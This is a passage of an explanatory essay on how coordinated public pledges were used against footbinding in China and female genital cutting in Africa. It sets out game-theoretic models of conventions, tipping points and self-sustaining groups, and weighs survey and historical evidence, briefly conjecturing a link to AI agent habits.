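# Coordinated pledges to abandon harmful customs, and what they offer operators of AI agents

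## Why do people keep a custom that most of them would rather drop?

In a coordinated pledge, members of a community publicly promise to give up a custom together, because each would lose by giving it up alone. Reformers in China used such pledges around 1900 against footbinding, which meant bending and tightly wrapping young girls' feet to keep them small. Development organisations have used them against female genital cutting in parts of Africa, and some opponents of duelling tried joint commitments. Scholars dispute how much the pledges achieved in all three cases. The method might also help the people and firms that run AI agents (programs built on AI models that act and deal with others under little supervision) if those agents settle into a harmful habit, but this is a conjecture that no one appears to have tested.

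The case for pledges starts from the claim that people can keep following a harmful custom that most of them dislike. One example is female genital cutting, which is any procedure that removes or injures part of a girl's or woman's external genitals for non-medical reasons. In infibulation, the severest form, the cutter closes the wound so that only a small opening remains. Bleeding, infection, infertility and dangerous childbirth can follow. Gerry Mackie's *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996) reports the results of a 1980 survey by the researcher Raqiya Abdalla of 70 female and 40 male university students in Somalia. In the survey, 60% of the women and 58% of the men wanted the practice abolished, yet 66% of the women and 50% of the men planned it for their own daughters.

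If all 70 women answered both questions, at least 18 of them wanted the practice gone and meant to continue it anyway. For the men, the minimum is only about three. The survey was small and covered educated people, so it cannot represent Somalia as a whole. Still, neither ignorance nor indifference explains those 18 answers. Abdalla's explanation was, "No one dares to be the first to abandon it."

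It is also hard to tell who insists on the custom. Mackie and LeJeune (2009) point out in *Social Dynamics of Abandonment of Harmful Practices* that mothers and grandmothers organise most female genital cutting, and surveys in eight African countries found more support for it among women than among men. When other researchers interviewed educated people in Sudan and Somalia, each sex blamed the other. That could be evasion, but it is also what one would expect if many men and women kept the custom up mainly because they thought the other sex required it.

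### Conventions, norms and the people who matter

The usual introductory example of a convention is the rule of the road. Few people care whether their country drives on the left or the right, as long as everyone does the same. In the 1960s the economist Thomas Schelling and the philosopher David Lewis analysed such situations as coordination games, in which each party does best by doing what the others do. These games can have several equilibria, which are patterns of behaviour that no one gains by departing from alone. A convention is an equilibrium of a coordination game that people follow because they expect others to follow it. Two drivers could agree on a side by talking, but millions cannot, so they go by precedent and expect others to keep to the same side as before.

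An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. Sweden drove on the left until 1967 while the rest of continental Europe drove on the right, and accidents increased as traffic across the borders grew. Even if every Swede had become convinced that the right was better, none could have switched alone, so the country had everyone switch at the same hour. Mackie also describes a religious party in Pakistan, where people drive on the left, which decreed that the pious must drive on the right. The party withdrew the decree within two weeks, after several serious accidents.

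People follow a social norm because they think others follow it and expect them to do the same, and those who break it are often penalized. Driving on the left in London is both a convention and a social norm. A motorist would keep left for his own safety even if nobody disapproved of straying across. But other motorists would also condemn him for it, and he would probably feel ashamed. Mackie and LeJeune use the example to show that several mechanisms can support one practice at once, so removing one of them may not change the practice.

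The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2014) stresses in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* that people's own opinions may have little effect on whether they follow a custom. Studies in social psychology often find no link between what people personally think is right and what they do. They find a stronger link between behaviour and what people think their group approves of, so people may follow a rule they oppose. Their belief about the group may even be false. This happens in pluralistic ignorance, where most people privately oppose a practice but believe that most others support it.

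"The group" here means the reference group, the people whose behaviour and approval matter to someone's choice. A driver's reference group is everyone else who uses the same roads. Mackie argues that for a family deciding whether to cut a daughter, it is chiefly the families with whom it intermarries, and that opinion elsewhere carries little weight. He contrasts infibulation with facial scarring, which was once common in Sudan but had fallen into disrepute among westernised young people in the capital. He guesses that pictures from abroad had widened the circle of people whose standards the young used to judge a face, while a family's honour still depended on the local marriage market.

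Sometimes the fear of ridicule matters more than marriage prospects. Field researchers in the Gambia, whose work Mackie and LeJeune discuss, heard little about marriage prospects and a good deal about ridicule. Uncut girls came home in tears because their friends had shunned them. One woman underwent cutting as an adult after her husband's other wives had looked down on her, and a co-wife congratulated her on her courage and gave her gold earrings and a ring. The reference group here is playmates and co-wives, and a promise between the parents of future brides and grooms would not obviously influence them.

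### The marriage market as a game

The standard account, though, is about marriage, and it is simple enough to write down. Efferson, Vogt and colleagues, in *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, set it out in a form that needs only two quantities. (They did so in order to test it, and their data from Sudan did not fit it.) Every family has sons and daughters and follows one of two strategies. A cutting family cuts its daughters and demands cut wives for its sons. A non-cutting family leaves its daughters uncut and demands uncut wives. Cutting costs a family *c*, which stands for the girl's pain, the risks to her health and the medical bills. A successful marriage is worth *b*, which is larger than *c*. Families meet at random, and a match succeeds only if both follow the same strategy. A family's payoff from one match is then:

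| | The other family cuts | The other family does not cut |
|---|---|---|
| **This family cuts** | *b* − *c* | −*c* |
| **This family does not cut** | 0 | *b* |

The top right-hand cell is the bleakest, because the family has borne the harm of the custom without gaining a marriage. Something like this seems to have happened in a village on the Nile in northern Sudan that switched from infibulation to a less severe form of cutting around 1969. The anthropologist Janice Boddy found a group of infibulated women there who had remained single while their younger sisters and cousins, who had the less severe cut, had married.

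Let *x* be the share of families that cut. A cutting family meets another cutting family with probability *x*, so on average it receives *xb* − *c*. A non-cutting family receives (1 − *x*)*b* on average. The two are equal when *x* = (*b* + *c*)/(2*b*). With the illustrative values *b* = 10 and *c* = 4, *x* is 14/20, or 70%.

| Share of families that cut | Average payoff from cutting | Average payoff from not cutting |
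|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 0 |
| 90% | 5 | 1 |
| 70% | 3 | 3 |
| 50% | 1 | 5 |
| 0% | −4 | 10 |

Efferson and colleagues assume that families move over time towards whichever strategy leaves them better off. When more than 70% of families cut, cutting is the better strategy, so more families take it up until all of them do. Below 70%, families abandon cutting until none do it. The model therefore has equilibria at 100%, 70% and 0%, but the one at 70% is unstable, since the smallest change in either direction moves the population to one of the other two. In a group of intermarrying families, either all should end up cutting or none should.

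This is how the theory can explain both customs that last for centuries and customs that vanish quickly. Each family receives 6 if everyone cuts and 10 if no one does. But a lone family that stops cutting falls from 6 to 0, and it falls almost as far if one family in ten has already stopped. At 70% the average payoff is 3, half of what families received when all of them cut, because so many matches fail. Gradual change would therefore make nearly everybody worse off for a time, which gives families good reason to turn back.

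The unstable point equals one half plus *c*/(2*b*), so it always lies above 50%, and a harmful custom needs more than a bare majority to keep itself going. The point also rises with *c*. If *c* were 8, cutting would hold only while more than 90% of families cut. However, nobody has measured *b* or *c*, and the model depends heavily on the assumption that a mismatch means no marriage at all.

### Why it matters whether anyone gains by cheating

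Many bad collective habits are instead social dilemmas, in which each party gains by breaking ranks even after everyone has switched to the better behaviour. Bicchieri's examples include pollution and saving energy. Tax evasion is another familiar case, since the evader uses the same public services as everyone else. Suppose that two factories share a lake, and that a filter costs its owner 4 and brings each factory 3 in cleaner water. If both install filters, each ends up with 2, and if neither does, each has 0. But if only one does, the other gets 3. Whatever the other factory does, each is better off by 1 without a filter.

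Once all families have stopped cutting, a family that breaks its promise receives −4 instead of 10, so the promise is self-enforcing. By contrast, two factory owners who promise to install filters each stand to gain by breaking the promise, and the gain is safer the more faithfully the other keeps it. Somebody therefore has to inspect the filters and fine any owner who has none. Laboratory versions of the social dilemma support this. Bicchieri notes that players tend to begin by cooperating, and that cooperation collapses once it starts to look costly. Even the families' promise holds only if enough of them make it.

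Wanting a custom abolished while planning to follow it is not a sure sign of people trapped in an inferior convention, as Mackie claims of the Somali students in Abdalla's survey. Their answers about cutting their daughters would look much the same in a social dilemma. A factory owner, for example, may sincerely want dumping abolished and still plan to dump next year. To tell the two situations apart, one would need to know whether the students would still have their daughters cut if no other Somali family did.

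Mackie and LeJeune rank four outcomes for a single family. The best is that nobody cuts, followed by the family cutting its own daughter while others do not, and then by everybody cutting. The worst is that the family leaves its daughter uncut while everyone else cuts. They rate cutting alone less harshly than Efferson and colleagues do, because they suppose it would still help the girl's marriage prospects. Both versions describe the same trap, in which a family does better to cut if the others cut and to stop if they stop.

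The argument depends, though, on how families rank the first two outcomes. If a cut daughter among uncut neighbours married so much better that it outweighed the harm, each family would gain by cutting, whatever the others did, and any agreement to abandon the custom would fail. This is a realistic possibility, since Mackie himself traces both footbinding and infibulation to competition among families to marry their daughters into higher ranks, in which a smaller foot was a sign of a better family. He plausibly holds that ordinary families no longer gain from this competition and are merely stuck with its result. But he also describes honour as a good that people value for how it ranks them against others, so some of the old rivalry may survive.

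Advocates of pledges do not rely on self-enforcement alone. Mackie and LeJeune recommend that a community that has given up cutting keep checking that its members comply, and put pressure on those who do not.

### Belief traps

Families often do not know what would happen if they dropped the custom. Mackie uses the term "belief trap" for a belief that people cannot revise because they think testing it is too risky. He reports that some Bambara people in Mali believe that contact with the clitoris during intercourse will kill a man, and that some groups in Nigeria believe that a baby will die if its head touches the clitoris at birth. Anyone who holds such a belief would think they had to risk a life to test it.

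Uniformity has much the same effect without any deadly threat. Where every woman has undergone infibulation, women have nobody to compare themselves with. Sudanese women told Hanny Lightfoot-Klein in interviews that their urination was "normal", but when she asked how long it took, they said about 15 minutes. In Sierra Leone, another researcher interviewed 50 women who had had sexual experience before they were cut. All of them reported less satisfaction afterwards, but none had connected the change with the operation until the researcher explained it.

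In the marriage model, this amounts to underestimating *c*. Families who think the cost is 1 when it is really 4 will keep cutting as long as more than 55% of families cut, while better-informed families would stop once the share fell below 70%. The custom can therefore survive defections that would otherwise have ended it.

At the extreme, people no longer see that they have a choice, which Mackie compares to the better outcome fading from the table of payoffs. One researcher interviewed 223 Malian women, many of whom had never thought of remaining uncut as an option. Mackie and LeJeune also describe a teacher who told a Bambara group about Chinese footbinding. The listeners were horrified that parents could do such a thing. The teacher replied that Europeans felt the same about parents who cut their daughters. When the group protested that they did it to help their daughters, the teacher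 answered that Chinese parents had bound their daughters' feet for the same reason.

The story comes from Mackie's own field notes, so it illustrates the idea more than it tests it. Mackie considers contact with people who live differently necessary but not sufficient for a community to abandon a convention. The Somali students of 1980 could already imagine an end to cutting, and most of them wanted it. On his reading, they lacked any assurance that other families would stop when they did.

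## How can a pledge by a few families change what everyone does?

Families caught in such a custom need to know that enough others will stop when they do. Mackie argued in 1996 that a pledge association can give them this assurance, even if it starts small. His example was the Chinese "natural-foot societies" of around 1900, whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. His argument for why such a promise could work is theoretical and uses a kind of chart he took from Schelling.

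### Two curves and two thresholds

The chart's horizontal axis is the number of other families that have given up the custom, from none on the left to all on the right. The vertical axis is how well a typical family does. Curve R is for a family that leaves its daughters' feet natural. It starts low, because a lone dissenter's daughters will not find husbands, and rises as more families join and the choice of spouses widens. Curve L is for a family that binds. Mackie has it rise to the right as well, because he thinks bound feet give a girl more of an edge when fewer girls have them. R starts below L, crosses it and ends above it.

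Mackie marks two points on the chart. The first, *k*, is the size of the self-sustaining group, where R reaches the height that L had at the far left, when everybody bound. If *k* families stop together, they do as well as they did under the old custom, and a larger group does better. The second, *t*, is the tipping point, where R crosses L. Until the association reaches *t*, families outside it have no reason to follow, but beyond that point any family that still binds would gain by stopping.

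UNICEF, the United Nations Children's Fund, later used the same chart in its advice on female genital cutting. Its *Coordinated Strategy to Abandon Female Genital Mutilation/Cutting in One Generation* (2007) scores the four outcomes that Mackie and LeJeune rank: 3 points if nobody cuts, 2 if a family cuts alone, 1 if everybody cuts and 0 if a family alone does not cut. With straight lines between these values, not cutting is worth 3*p* when a share *p* of families has stopped, and cutting is worth 1 + *p*. These payoffs imply that *k* is one third and *t* is one half, though UNICEF does not print either figure. At *k*, the families that have stopped have a much poorer choice of spouses than before, but their daughters' better health exactly makes up for it.

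### How the market tips

In Mackie's account, a group of size *k* organises first, which he supposes is fairly easy, while gathering *t* families at once is much harder. Members then have a reason to recruit, because each new member widens the others' choice of spouses. They also tell people about the harm the custom does and the advantages of giving it up. People who believe them think less of the custom and more of the alternative, even while they still follow the custom. This lowers L and raises R, which shifts both thresholds to the left. If the tipping point drops below the size of the group that has already organised, the rest of the market follows.

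Suppose, using UNICEF's payoffs, that education lowers the value of cutting by 0.5 points, whatever others do. The tipping point falls from 50% to 25%, so a group of one third is already past it. If education lowered the value by only 0.2 points, the tipping point would be 40%, and the same group would be too small. Mackie acknowledges that the new tipping point falls below the old *k* because of the way he drew the curves. The sequence is therefore possible, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

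Information alone could in principle end a custom, but only if it made people think so badly of the custom that they would drop it even if nobody else did. In the marriage model of Efferson and colleagues, this means believing that the harm from cutting, *c*, outweighs the value of a marriage, *b*. A campaign that falls short of this can change many minds without changing any behaviour. Mackie concludes that reformers should measure progress by attitudes until the shift comes. This follows from the theory, but it also makes the theory hard to refute in the meantime, because a campaign close to success and one that is failing can both leave the custom as common as it was.

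His analogy is a theatre audience. The tallest people have taken the front row and stand up to see over the edge of the stage, so everyone behind them has to stand too. The people behind see no better than before, and their legs get sore. Over time the tall people leave, and the rest forget that audiences ever sat. Visitors mention that people sit in other theatres, but anyone who tries it alone sees only the backs of the people in front. Then a column of people, one behind another, agrees to sit. Their view is poor but they are comfortable, and they now have good reason to persuade the columns on either side to sit too.

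A column does better than the same number of people scattered around the hall, because each member sits behind another member. It also matters that people who keep standing lose nothing when others sit, and they probably see better.

Marriage markets also overlap. Families in one village find some spouses in the next, so once families in one market have abandoned the custom, they may form a large enough group in a neighbouring market to start the change there. Mackie thinks a whole region could change this way, market by market.

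### What the promise about sons adds

Suppose that 30 families in a village of 100 leave their daughters uncut but let their sons marry anyone. The other 70 families insist on cut brides, so the uncut girls can marry only sons of the 30, and each of those sons who marries a cut woman leaves one fewer husband for them. A promise that these sons will marry only uncut women keeps them available to the uncut girls, and each family that joins the association adds sons as well as daughters. The promise also reduces the number of families whose sons might marry a cut girl from 100 to 70.

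However, families who pledge give up most of the village's brides for their sons. In the marriage model, each family gets one chance meeting, so a son who turns down a cut bride stays single, and his refusal doesn't help any uncut girl. It would help only if he then found an uncut bride, so the value of the pledge depends on whether members can find one another.

### What publicity adds

Parents usually bind a girl's feet or cut her genitals when she is about six to eight, years before she marries. They therefore need to know how many families will have left the custom by the time she marries, and a public promise is evidence about that. Mackie suggests in a footnote that reformers could tell parents to wait, because a coming change might make cut daughters unmarriageable. If parents believed this and waited, the warning would come true. If the change did not come, he adds, families would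 be more firmly trapped in the custom than before.

Publicity probably matters more for genital cutting than for footbinding. Anyone could see unbound feet in the street, so people could judge how far footbinding had declined. Families who have stopped cutting look like any others, so a declaration may be the only way for their neighbours to find out. UNICEF therefore recommends a public occasion where people see both that most families are willing to stop and that most do.

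A family that breaks a public promise also loses face. Mackie thinks this was a strong deterrent in China, where families guarded their honour closely. If he is right, families kept their pledges out of the same concern for reputation that had kept them binding their daughters' feet.

A promise can also be conditional. In its summary of Mackie and LeJeune's paper, the Communication Initiative, a development network, describes first movers who resolve to stop on condition that others do. Nobody is then put at a disadvantage by stopping early. If a pledge takes effect only once *k* families have signed, and all of them keep it, no signatory ends up worse off than under the old custom.

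### Do the remaining families gain or lose as others leave?

Mackie puts *k* before *t*, but in the marriage model the order is reversed. With *b* = 10 and *c* = 4 as before, *t* is 30%, because cutting prevails only when more than 70% of families cut. A family receives 6 when everyone cuts, and a family that has stopped receives 10 times the share of other families that have stopped. It does not get back to 6 until 60% have stopped, so *k* is 60%.

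The difference depends on what happens to the families that keep the custom. At *k*, pledgers do exactly as well as everybody did before. If the families that keep the custom have gained by then, they are better off than the pledgers, and more families must pledge before the two groups do equally well. If they have lost, the pledgers are already better off. This table uses UNICEF's payoffs for the first case and the marriage model for the second.

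| | Keepers gain as others leave | Keepers lose as others leave |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff while everyone keeps the custom | 1 | 6 |
| Self-sustaining group, *k* | 33% | 60% |
| Tipping point, *t* | 50% | 30% |
| A pledger's payoff when 40% have pledged | 1.2 | 4 |
| A keeper's payoff when 40% have pledged | 1.4 | 2 |

When keepers gain, an association of 40% leaves its members better off than before, but each could do better still by quietly going back to the custom. Mackie wrote in 1996 that any temptation to break the pledge disappears at *k*, but on his own curves it lasts until *t*. UNICEF likewise describes the first group as "not stable in the long run" and says it has to recruit urgently. Until the association reaches *t*, something else must hold it together, such as the loss of face a family suffers for breaking the pledge. In this example, that loss would have to be at least 0.2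 when 40% have pledged, and 0.33 at *k*.

When keepers lose and 40% of families have pledged, no pledger has a reason to break the pledge alone, because pledgers receive twice as much as keepers. But both groups are worse off than before anyone pledged, so it is hard to get people to start and then to keep them from abandoning the pledge together. A conditional promise suits this case well, while penalties for breaking a promise would add little once 30% had joined.

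It is not clear which case is realistic. Mackie thinks keepers gain because families compete for rank, which may be true of families near the top. But the promise about sons leaves the keepers' daughters with fewer suitors. Novak's *Persistent Norms and Tipping Points* (2016) assumes that keepers lose, partly because their daughters' marriage prospects shrink. Nobody seems to have measured whether keepers gain or lose.

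The answer also affects how small a pledge can be. Mackie writes in a later chapter, *Female Genital Cutting*, that the critical mass "definitely need not be a majority". In the marriage model, the tipping point is always below half, but *k* is below half only if the harm of cutting is worth more than half the value of a marriage. When families learn that the harm of cutting is 4 rather than 1, *k* falls from 90% to 60%, and the tipping point falls too.

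### What if the pledgers marry one another?

UNICEF claims that a few dozen people can, after some work, bring along a village of 2,000, but its own payoffs imply that more are needed. In a village that size, *k* is about 670, or one third, before the education campaign and still more than 300 after it. Both figures apply only if pledgers meet each other as often as they would by chance, and an association could arrange for them to meet more often.

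The following calculation extends the marriage model to cover such arrangements. It is original arithmetic, and no one has tested it. Let *a* be the share of a pledger's matches that take place with other pledgers by arrangement (in-group matching), and let the remaining matches be random. Assume for now that families who keep the custom also make a share *a* of their matches among themselves. If a share *p* of families has pledged, then:

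- a pledger receives *ab* + (1 − *a*)*pb*
- a keeper receives *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*)*b* − *c*

The two are equal when *p* = 1/2 − *c*/(2*b*(1 − *a*)), which is the new tipping point. In this model *k* is always twice as large, as long as the result is above zero. With *b* = 10 and *c* = 4:

| Share of matches made in-group, *a* | Tipping point, *t* | Self-sustaining group, *k* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 60% |
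| 0.25 | 23% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 0% |

At *a* = 0.6 a group of any size is enough, because a pledger can then count on 6 from arranged matches alone, which is what a cutting family receives when everybody cuts. The pledger gains more from any other pledgers it happens to meet. In general, any group suffices once *a* reaches 1 − *c*/*b*, so the more harmful the custom is, the fewer matches the pledgers have to arrange.

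If only the pledgers arrange matches, the figure for *a* = 0.5 rises from 10% to 12.5%. Pledgers who settle half their marriages privately make up less of the open market, so their other matches go less well. The last row does not change.

In practice, a pledging group can be too small. Ten families in a village of 100 would have to find half of their children's spouses among themselves, when chance would give them about a tenth, and they may not have enough sons and daughters of the right age. Where custom forbids marriage within a lineage, as it generally did in China, a pledge among close kin would produce no spouses. In the formula, a match within the association is as good as any other, however few families belong to it. Mackie's own R curve is more realistic here, because it rises with the number of spouses to choose from.

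The number of families who pledge matters as well as their share of the population. Mackie compares a single uncut family in a village of 100 with 100 uncut families in a city of 10,000. Both are 1% of the total, but the 100 families can marry among themselves, provided "there is a way they can find one another". Members of a church congregation, where the Chinese pledges began, meet every week and know each other's children. City families who each decide privately to stop may never hear of one another, so even a large number of them might do no better than a lone family. UNICEF records that the Chinese campaigners registered individual names at public meetings. If members could consult the register, they could also have used it to look for a son-in-law.

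### Will families keep the promise?

A pledge not to cut a seven-year-old girl has to last until she marries, perhaps ten years later, and her parents could change their minds and have her cut at any time before then. Families with small boys won't have to act on their promise about sons until even later. A family could easily keep its word about a daughter and then make an exception for a son who wants to marry a girl who has been cut.

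Families can also hide a broken promise about their daughters more easily with genital cutting than with footbinding, so loss of face may deter them less in the setting where Mackie hoped to apply the method. In UC San Diego's *It takes a village or 10*, he describes the declaration as a high point, after which more families stop as they see that enough others are changing. This is more cautious than his 1996 claim that temptation ends at *k*, and it allows for many families who declare but do not stop at once.

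### Are all families alike?

Mackie draws the same pair of curves for every family. He allows that a small core of zealots, who think the custom far worse than their neighbours do, could organise at a smaller *k* and win others over. UNICEF likewise expects a few eager pioneers, many typical families, and a few stragglers who may never stop. Neither works out how these differences would change the tipping point.

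Novak's *Beyond the Tipping Point*, from Colby College, gives each family its own threshold, the share of others who must stop cutting before it will. The idea goes back to the sociologist Mark Granovetter's work on riots. In Novak's example, one family needs half the community to stop first and another needs 70%. Suppose that in a village of 100 families, 20 will stop whatever the others do, 30 will stop once 20 have, and 50 will stop only once 70 have. The 20 stop, the 30 follow, and the process ends there, with half the village still cutting. This kind of halfway state can't last if all families are alike.

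A pledge by 30 families has no lasting effect in this village if all of them are among the 50 who would have stopped anyway. If 20 reluctant families joined as well, they would bring the number stopping from 50 to 70, and the rest would follow. If the reluctant families would never stop, whatever others did, there would be no tipping point.

To see which picture fits, Novak used national surveys from Burkina Faso covering 7,629 mothers with a daughter aged 11 or older. For each daughter, Novak calculated how common cutting had been among girls born five years earlier in the same province, or in the same ethnic group within the province. Families facing the same local rate made different choices, as they would if their thresholds differed. Still, for every 10 percentage points the local rate was higher, a girl was about 7 to 8 points more likely to undergo cutting. With the local rate held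 constant, daughters of mothers with some schooling were 5 to 6 points less likely to undergo it, though Novak does not claim that the schooling caused this.

These results do not rule out tipping. Novak concludes that many communities in Burkina Faso have a tipping point and have probably passed it, while communities elsewhere may have none. The evidence that thresholds differ is also limited, because Novak can tell only whether a family's threshold is above or below the local rate, and because Burkina Faso's 45 provinces are each much larger than a group of intermarrying families. If every family cut in half of a province's villages and none did in the other half, the province's rate would be 50%, and its families would seem to have different thresholds even if Mackie were right about every village.

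## Did the pledge societies end footbinding in China?

Mackie built his theory on footbinding, so the evidence should fit it best here. He thinks the pledge societies ended a custom about a thousand years old within a generation. Several researchers who have since interviewed the last women to grow up with bound feet think cheap factory cloth ended it, by making the work that girls with bound feet did at home worthless.

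Footbinding probably began among dancers at the imperial palace in the tenth or eleventh century. From there it spread to the upper classes and then down the social scale. By 1835, 50% to 80% of women had bound feet, depending on the place. The main exceptions were women whose poor families needed them to work in the fields or workshops. Mothers usually did the binding. They bent the four smaller toes under the foot, forced the sole towards the heel and wound a tight bandage that stayed on day and night. The first six to ten years were extremely painful, and Mackie cites an estimate that perhaps one girl in ten died. A milder form left the arch intact, and a woman could later take off the bandages and recover some of her ability to walk.

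### From imperial bans to pledges

China's rulers tried to ban footbinding long before the pledge societies existed. The Manchu dynasty, whose own people did not bind their feet, outlawed it in 1665 with severe penalties, but the ban failed completely. Another edict failed in 1847. Influential scholars condemned footbinding throughout the nineteenth century, also without visible effect.

In 1874 missionaries founded an anti-footbinding society for their Chinese converts. They took the idea from the American temperance movement, whose members pledged to give up alcohol. Members of the society pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet, and Mackie later took this pledge as his model. In 1895 Western women in Shanghai founded the Natural Foot Society to reach the Chinese elite outside the churches. Chinese reformers set up their own Anti-Footbinding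 Society in Shanghai in 1897, and it reportedly grew to 300,000 members.

The first members made their promise in front of their congregation, with the family's honour at stake. Reformers outside the churches copied the public pledge, but they had no congregation to see that members kept it. Converts' families may also have kept their word to protect their place in the church or school, since missionaries forbade their converts and students to bind (Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips, 2018, *Economic correlates of footbinding*).

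Besides collecting pledges, the societies argued that binding was harmful and made China look ridiculous abroad. Reformers close to the throne used a similar argument to persuade the emperor to ban the custom in 1898. The court soon withdrew the ban, then restored it in 1905. By 1908 leading Chinese opinion had turned against binding, and a committee of Chinese women took over the Natural Foot Society. The new republican government imposed its own ban in 1912. Because the state and the societies were pressing for the same change at the same time, it is hard to say which of them parents were responding to.

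The societies' 300,000 members were also a tiny share of China's roughly 400 million people. Even if every member had signed for a household of five, the pledges would have covered less than 0.4% of the population. By the reasoning about self-sustaining groups, the societies could have changed a marriage market only if members clustered in the same towns and married one another. Nobody seems to have established how much members did so, or how many kept their pledge.

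### Mackie's case for the pledges

Mackie relies partly on how fast the custom ended. His figures come from Tinghsien, a conservative rural district 125 miles south of Beijing that the sociologist Sidney Gamble studied. In Mackie's summary, 99% of the population had bound feet in 1889, 94% in 1899 and none in 1919.

These figures must describe successive groups of girls rather than all the women alive in each year, because women who grew up with bound feet in the 1890s were only in their twenties and thirties by 1919, and they had not all died or recovered. The dates are probably years of birth. If so, girls born in 1919 reached binding age around 1925, and the fall from 94% to zero took place between about 1905 and 1925, much of it after the republic's ban. If the dates are instead the years in which girls reached binding age, the fall was over by 1919. Either way, the fall was fast, and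 nearly all the girls in the 1899 group still had bound feet a quarter of a century or more after the first pledges.

Mackie's second argument is that footbinding did not fade along with other old family customs as China developed, because marriage modernised later and more slowly. Footbinding disappeared from the cities between 1895 and 1912. In a survey of Chinese cities in 1982–83, parents had chosen the spouse in 54% of marriages from 1900 to 1938, 31% of those from 1946 to 1949, and 1% of those from 1977 to 1982.

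This comparison is weaker than it looks because most of the marriages in the earliest group must date from the 1920s and 1930s. Someone who married in 1900 would have been about 100 years old at the time of the survey. We can therefore learn little from this group about how city families arranged marriages in 1900. More importantly, a decline in home textile work could have ended footbinding without any change in how people chose spouses.

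A third argument comes from the missionary Justus Doolittle, who reported in 1865 that many poor families struggled to bring up daughters with small feet in the hope of a better living. He thought that nearly all women would have small feet within a generation or two if people were less poor. Mackie asks why the custom should have ended just as it was becoming more affordable. Later surveys support Doolittle to some extent, because better-off village families were more likely to bind. But families also needed some capital for a spinning wheel, a loom and raw cotton, so wealth could have encouraged binding through textile work as well as through marriage.

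### The case for textile work

Shortly before Mackie's article went to press in 1996, the anthropologist Hill Gates showed him some of her unpublished survey results from China. Her interviewees almost never remembered hearing propaganda against footbinding. She also found more bound feet in places where women could do productive work sitting down, such as making cloth at home. She argued that binding declined as factories undercut home-made goods, and that the societies probably had little to do with it, except perhaps among elites and in cities.

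Bossen and Gates (2017) developed this into a full account in *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, using interviews with 1,800 elderly women in northern and south-western China. They argue that binding was a way to make very young girls sit still and work with their hands. Mothers taught girls to spin and weave while their feet were being reshaped, because many village families depended on selling what the girls made. Footbinding died out once factories made this work unprofitable. Their dates also differ from Mackie's, with women still binding their daughters' feet through famine, revolution and civil war, into the 1920s and 1930s.

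Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips tested the link between footbinding and work on a larger sample of 7,683 women, of whom 4,973 lived in Sichuan and 2,710 in eleven other inland provinces. Most were born between 1905 and 1942, and 57% of those born before 1943 had ever had bound feet, even briefly. The researchers compared girls who made goods for sale, wages or barter with girls who did not, controlling for county, year of birth, family wealth and education.

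Girls who did such work were modestly more likely to have bound feet, 1.24 times as likely in the eleven provinces and 1.05 times as likely in Sichuan. When the researchers re-ran the analysis on 10,000 random resamplings, the Sichuan result remained statistically significant and the eleven-province result narrowly did not. They suspect the latter is because the kind of handwork that mattered differed from region to region. Judging by the coefficients in their models, handwork for sale made about as much difference as being born two years earlier in the eleven provinces, or three years earlier in Sichuan. That is a small effect compared with a decline that took decades. However, if cheap cloth reached a whole county at once, the models would attribute its effect to the year of birth, so they may understate that effect.

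Two other results fit poorly with the idea that binding served to keep young girls at work. The girls were about five when binding began, but the typical spinner did not learn to spin until about 11. They may have done other handwork before that. Among 137 spinners with full records, those with bound feet produced about as much thread a day as the others. The second result also counts against the older belief that bound feet made girls an economic burden.

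Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips think footbinding ended in each place when railways, dredged rivers or better roads brought in factory thread and cloth. Women recalled that in some markets raw cotton came to cost more than the thread they could spin from it. *Footbinding, Industrialization, and Evolutionary Explanation* (Brown 2016) reports that one of these women lived in Ding County, the modern spelling of Mackie's Tinghsien. In the eleven-province model, girls in that county were less likely to have bound feet than comparable girls in any other county. Mackie's example of a rapid end therefore comes from a place where footbinding ended unusually early and home spinning had also lost its market.

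Hand spinning continued. In a county two days' walk from Wuhan, women still used single-spindle wheels in 1949 and often much later. The explanation therefore depends on the thread losing its value. There are no price records for these villages, only what women and former traders remembered, and a memory of a market 60 years earlier is a weak basis for dating that loss.

In *The Shaping of a Gender Norm*, Fan and Wu (2023) offer an economic explanation for the rise of footbinding based on competition for husbands. They argue that when men's chances of moving up or down in society widened, a good match became more valuable, and parents bound their daughters' feet to improve their chances of one. Fewer families did so where they would lose more by giving up women's labour. The archival evidence fits both predictions, but it concerns the custom's spread more than its end, and other economists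 have criticised it as a small sample of people's recollections.

### Can both explanations be right?

Mackie replied to Gates in a footnote that her data and parts of her theory complemented his own. He saw signs in her work that the societies and the example of the elite had influenced villagers indirectly. He pointed out that his theory allows for a trade-off between a better marriage and the family's need for heavy labour, a trade-off Gates had found families discussing openly. He also noted her observation that footbinding disappeared for good, while other customs concerning women changed unevenly.

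The trade-off does fit the marriage model, in which a girl's earnings from seated work would offset some of what her family loses by binding her feet. By taking away those earnings, factory cloth could have made the reformers' task much easier, or even unnecessary.

The societies' indirect influence is harder to check because city habits and factory thread spread along the same rivers and railways. A family that stopped footbinding to copy the city would have done so at about the same time as a family that stopped because it could no longer sell its thread. The permanence of the change does not distinguish the two explanations either, since a convention that has tipped should not tip back, and the factories stayed too.

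The women's beliefs about marriage pose a more serious problem for Mackie. In earlier work on the same surveys, Brown and her colleagues found that for most rural women, bound feet made no significant difference to whether they married or whether they married into a better-off family. The women believed that binding led to better marriages, and they still believed it after the custom had ended. A mistaken belief is enough to sustain a convention, but if parents stopped binding while people still held this belief, they must have stopped for some reason other than a change in expectations about marriage. The women gave these answers in old age, so their memories may not match what their parents thought at the time.

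### Taiwan: a campaign, a sugar boom and a ban

The causes are easier to separate in Taiwan, because Japanese census-takers recorded bound feet and the main events did not all happen at once. *Sweet Unbinding* (Cheng, Fan and Wu, 2021) uses these records. Japan took over the island in 1895 and regarded footbinding as a corrupt custom, but fear of unrest kept it from banning the practice at first. Instead, it ran articles in the press, sent doctors to speak in schools, and sponsored natural-foot societies led by local notables.

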